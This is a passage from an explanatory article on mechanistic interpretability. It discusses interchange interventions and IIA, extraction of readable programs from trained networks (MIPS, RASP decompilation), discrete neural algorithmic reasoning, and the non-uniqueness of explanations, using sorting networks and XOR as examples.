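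In an intervention, a researcher changes the stored value and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. On the list 3 1 2 1, the counting sorter should finish reading with counts of 2, 1 and 1 for the values 1, 2 and 3. The researcher could then run it on 2 2 3 1, which has two 2s, and copy only the part of the state that supposedly counts 2s into the run on 3 1 2 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now write 1 1 2 2 3. Neither list produces that output on its own, so a correct prediction is unlikely to be luck.

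Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They summarize many such tests as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = share of pairs (x, x′) for which N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, v ← v(x′))

N is the network and A is the hypothesised algorithm. v is a variable in the algorithm, and h is the part of the network that is supposed to hold v. The arrow means that both run on input x, but with the value of v or h taken from a run on x′. An IIA of 1 means that every prediction was correct.

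Erasing the tape makes both the insertion sorter and the address sorter lose their items, but replacing the items can distinguish the two. After the insertion sorter processes the first three items of 3 1 2 1, its tape holds 1 2 3. If a researcher replaces these with 4 5 6, the sorter should write the final 1 to the first cell instead of the second. The address sorter should write the 1 to the same row whatever is on the tape.

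The kind of intervention matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered questions about capital cities. This cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons seemed to matter to the answer.

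When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network depended on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about any particular city.

A sorting network might fail when its tape is erased only because it has never encountered a blank tape at that stage. Replacing the tape with one from a run on another list is a better test. If the network uses the tape, it should write the other list in order.

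### Extracting a program

Interventions can only test a procedure that someone has already thought of. With program extraction, researchers try to find the procedure by converting the trained network into readable code.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that extracts the procedure a recurrent network has learned. MIPS searches for a very small network that makes no errors on the test inputs, then simplifies the network's weights and groups its internal states into clusters. If the clusters correspond to bits or whole numbers, MIPS looks for short formulas that describe how the network moves between them and writes the result in Python.

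For binary addition, the internal states formed four clusters, which represented the possible combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. In slightly different words, the extracted program repeats these steps for each pair of input bits:

```
output = 1 if an odd number of (carry, first bit, second bit) are 1, else 0
carry  = 1 if at least two of (carry, first bit, second bit) are 1, else 0
```

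Both lines use the carry from the previous position. This is the standard ripple-carry adder, and Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, which matched the program on the test inputs but could still build up small errors in its internal state on much longer numbers.

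MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote code from examples of each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers included only tasks that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from extracting the program, not from training the network.

MIPS was not tested on sorting. The closest tasks were tracking the smallest or largest number so far, an operation selection sort depends on, and MIPS failed at both. It also failed to extract a program that finds the most frequent value. Michaud and colleagues explain that the network used continuous quantities for that task, while MIPS is designed for a finite set of states. A controller that counts with slightly inexact numbers could cause the same difficulty. On some other tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of transitions,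 and no simple formula fitted the rest.

The code's readability also depended on the simplification. One version of the program for adding up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483, while a simpler version was easy to understand because it just stored the five numbers and added them.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted a sorting program from a small transformer. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. Their method rewrites the whole network as a program, then removes the parts that have little effect on its predictions. For one four-layer network that found the most frequent symbol in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

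The sorting program uses attention to scan repeatedly, as other small sorting transformers do. A separate operation picks the number with the most attention, and the program writes an end marker when no larger number remains. The researchers couldn't replace the picking operation with one from their library, so they worked out what it did by looking at sample inputs.

Huang and colleagues accept an extracted program if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of random inputs. An accepted program can therefore still disagree with the network on the kinds of input that random tests miss, such as lists of closely spaced numbers.

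The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network handled the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network did. For networks trained to recognise which symbols could come next in strings that follow formal rules, extraction worked for 9 of the 14 sets of rules on which networks handled longer inputs, and for none of the other three.

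A short extracted program is good evidence that a network has learned something general. A failed extraction is harder to interpret, because extraction also failed on five networks that worked on inputs longer than those in training. The method is least helpful for ad hoc procedures that work only near the training lengths, because it seems unable to recover a program from networks that use them.

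### Checking every transition

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes training networks that already have a finite set of states, which makes extraction unnecessary. It covers six graph problems, such as finding shortest paths, but not sorting.

In their design, every node and every link in the graph has one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a node receives a message from exactly one neighbour (or from itself), and its next state depends only on this message and its current state:

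x′ = F(x, m)

With K possible states and M possible messages, there are K × M cases to check, regardless of the graph's size. The number of cases for links is similarly limited. Numbers such as distances remain outside the states. The network uses them to choose between neighbours and can move, add or increment them, but it doesn't have to learn arithmetic.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that every transition matched the intended algorithm and that the attention mechanism selected the right neighbour. If both conditions hold, the network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size, for the same reason that Cai and colleagues' recursive network sorts a list of any length. They trained the networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes and found no errors in tests on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Without the restriction to fixed states, the design did no better than ordinary graph networks.

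This proof, like Cai and colleagues', covers only the trained networks that the researchers checked. Training also required hints, a form of execution trace that gives the algorithm's correct state at every step.

They also tried training networks without hints on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers of increasing distance from a starting node. No network achieved a perfect score. The best ones tended to use their k states to number the first k layers, and they made errors beyond those layers. Like the reversal controllers that counted their steps, these networks had learned a procedure that works only up to a maximum size.

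The correct procedure needs only two states per node and two per link. A network with so few states can't number the layers, so a perfect score on sufficiently varied tests would imply that it works on any graph. Limiting the number of states makes ordinary tests much more informative but also makes training harder. Selection sort seems a natural next case, because the design can already pick the smallest of several numbers.

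### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even a hypothesis that passes every intervention may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

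(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. The researchers then took two candidate formulas and searched for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for both formulas.

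The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that the researchers added. There are ten billion possible lists of five numbers from 1 to 100, which should exclude far more explanations, although nobody has counted how many would remain for a sorting network. More varied data do not necessarily remove the problem. In the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' output.

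Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identified a deeper problem with IIA in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The test requires a map between the network's internal state and the algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if the internal state still determines the input, the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. It can then convert any change to those variables into a state that produces the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

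In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but would miss any information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as a model trained, so the complexity of the map may provide information that IIA alone does not.

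Yavuz looked for alternative explanations in three pretrained language models, using questions that required two steps, such as going from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

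More encouragingly, Huang and colleagues report that different random seeds and pruning settings can yield different programs, but that the programs are often similar in practice. They compared readable programs, while Yavuz compared groups of neurons. The two findings can both be true because the same procedure can be located in many possible parts of a network.

Simplicity is one way to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests looking for explanations that are complete and have no unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a match between algorithm and network under intervention as necessary for a valid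 interpretation, which allows for further requirements.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the more practical option of accepting several explanations, as long as they predict and help control what the network does. For a sorter, it then matters whether the remaining explanations predict different outputs. Two explanations that place the counter for 2s in different neurons predict the same output for every list. If one explanation is that the network counts and another is that it writes values to addresses, testing it on a list of five numbers between 41 and 50 will usually show which is right.
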